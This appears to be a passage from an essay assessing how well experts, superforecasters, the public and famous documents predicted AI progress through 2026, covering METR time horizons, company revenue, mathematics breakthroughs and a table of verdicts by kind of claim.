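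The time-horizon forecasts are easier to explain. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching 3.4 hours by December takes 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. Recent doublings had been about twice as fast. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

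In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the horizon is six hours at the end of 2026, as Todd expects, it would reach eight hours by about the end of March 2027 even at the old seven-month doubling time.

The panel still expects AGI to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The paper defines AGI as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of using people.

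Forecasting what a panel will agree on is slightly different from forecasting the event itself. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report of an earlier question of this kind after readers objected that it had treated a forecast of the panel's opinion as a probability.

Extrapolating existing revenue growth would have been more accurate than most people's judgement. Epoch AI estimated that revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic, which implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August 2026, at $43 billion. Anthropic did so earlier. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues told a reader that extending straight lines on a graph to the end of the year gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but that they found it hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. Axios (2026) reported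 in late July that the two companies together were on course for about $120 billion a year, with Anthropic making up 60%. Few people overestimated revenue, but Todd probably did, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours in December, a little above what the trend since 2019 implied. The best model measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too low. That estimate was very rough, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

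She also named ten tasks, in pairs. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If those odds were right, AI should do about five of the ten. Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, went through them in mid-August, with more than four months left:

- Done: the easier video-game task, and the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad.
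- Probably done: a simple story game made from a one-paragraph prompt, and mathematics good enough for a top journal, though some readers doubted that AI could write the paper without help.
- Close or unclear: a coherent four-minute film, and planning a child's birthday party for about 20 guests.
- Not done: a wedding for 100 guests, a ten-minute film of festival quality, top-level play in a harder video game, and a story game as good as two named favourites.

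Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on track. Her predictions for the film and the party could still prove too fast, since she had thought both likely. The party is a reason for caution about benchmarks, because AI seems to have every skill the task requires, but Cotra could find no documented case of AI doing the whole job. She also says she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than ordinary work.

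### The mathematics surprise

No group's forecasts were further off than AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. In its December 2024 survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054.

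OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes a reported 10,000 AI agents working together and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

Others who considered the question later were only somewhat closer:

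| Who | Asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |

The LEAP question was easier to satisfy because it also counted AI that substantially helped human mathematicians. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, which the median alone does not show.

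The researchers' median doesn't mean that most of them ruled out an early solution. But other results from the same series of surveys suggest that few respondents work from a consistent model of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% date of 2116. Although the two questions describe nearly the same thing, the change in wording moved the date by 69 years.

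Todd says his own forecast was wrong because he didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. AI scores on FrontierMath passed 90% in the same month as the Navier–Stokes solution.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

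In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The outcome fell within Todd's range for three of his own five formal forecasts, and the other two were much too slow.

His main explanation is that progress sped up in 2024 and few people trusted the change. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued.

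He also misread steady progress on a logarithmic scale. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step for a model at 10% takes it to 20%, but he had tended to expect about 12%. Scores can't keep doubling once they get near 100%, so the ratio of right to wrong answers is a better guide there. On FrontierMath it gives:

- Late 2024: 2% right and 98% wrong, a ratio of 0.02
- End of 2025: 40% right and 60% wrong, a ratio of 0.67, about 33 times higher
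- End of 2026, if the ratio rises 33-fold again: 22, or 96% right

The actual score in September was 94%. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and it is easy to find a rule that fits afterwards. Still, someone who had applied this rule at the start of 2026 would have made a more accurate forecast than Todd and most of the LEAP panel.

Todd's comparison has limits. It is one person's assessment of a contest he had taken part in, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030. It also covers only eighteen months, all during a period of fast progress, when anyone who tended to forecast high would look good. People who tended to forecast low would have done better on the 2022 tournament's questions about hydrogen and carbon capture.

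The choice of questions matters even more. Most people's forecasts for benchmarks and revenue were too low, but most people also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results badly overstate what AI can do on real research work. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had allowed for the same problem by halving METR's numbers.

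If Naam is right, the panel may have been roughly accurate, or even too bold, about useful work, even though it seemed far too cautious about time horizons. But his argument can't explain the revenue, which comes from customers using AI on their own messy tasks, or the mathematics, which involved real problems.

### Did the famous forecasts do better?

A few questions are close enough to compare directly:

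| Subject | People who answered questions | Famous forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | Superforecasters: $35 million by the end of 2024 | Cotra: $1 billion in 2025 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | AI Digest survey: 88% in December | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-year | 74.5% by mid-year, 80.9% in December |
| OSWorld in 2025 | AI Digest survey: 60% in December | *AI 2027*: 65% by August | About 62% in September, 72.6% in December |
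| Revenue at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: $16 billion for three companies | *AI 2027*: $18 billion for the leader alone | $30.4 billion for the three, about $20 billion for the leader |
| Revenue in 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for two companies in December | Aschenbrenner: $100 billion for one company by mid-year | About $100 billion for the two in July |

The famous forecasts of spending and revenue were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters'. Cotra's spending forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, while the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of about ten. Aschenbrenner predicted that revenue would grow faster than it did, but his forecast was also closer than theirs.

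*AI 2027* and the survey differed little in accuracy on test scores. *AI 2027* was within weeks on OSWorld, where the survey was too low, but both were too high on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* also had the advantage of being published in April 2025, more than two months after the survey closed. It made the same mistake as the survey about public concern.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts differed most from those of surveyed AI researchers on mathematics. He expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2026, while the typical researcher expected a famous open problem to remain unsolved until the 2050s. He didn't predict that any particular problem would be solved, but a mathematician who had planned around his essay would have been much better prepared than one who had relied on the survey.

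This comparison favours the famous documents, because people remember the ones that came close, whereas the hundreds of survey respondents weren't selected in hindsight. A fairer standard is a forecaster who publishes every year and keeps all the results, as the annual State of AI Report does. The report grades its own forecasts and gives half credit for partial hits. Its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% for industry and 63% for research, but only 38% each for geopolitics and investment, which had just four forecasts each. Many of the misses were forecasts of the right development too early. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year.

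### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Superforecasters in 2022: the most expensive AI experiment costs $35 million by the end of 2024 | Too slow |
| Capability | Steinhardt's forecasters: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Too slow |
| Capability | 2022 tournament: AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 is very unlikely | Too slow |
| Capability | AI Digest survey: 40% on FrontierMath and 1.1 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025 | Right |
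| Capability | AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Capability | LEAP experts: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Too slow |
| Capability | LEAP experts: an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | Too slow |
| Capability | AI researchers in 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | Too slow |
| Capability | Cotra: a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Too slow, in her own judgement |
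| Capability | LEAP experts: AGI around 2050, if it comes this century | Not yet due |
| Economy | AI Digest survey: $16 billion for three AI companies at the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Economy | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Too slow |
| Economy | Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 | Right |
| Politics | AI Digest survey: 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem in 2025 | Too fast |
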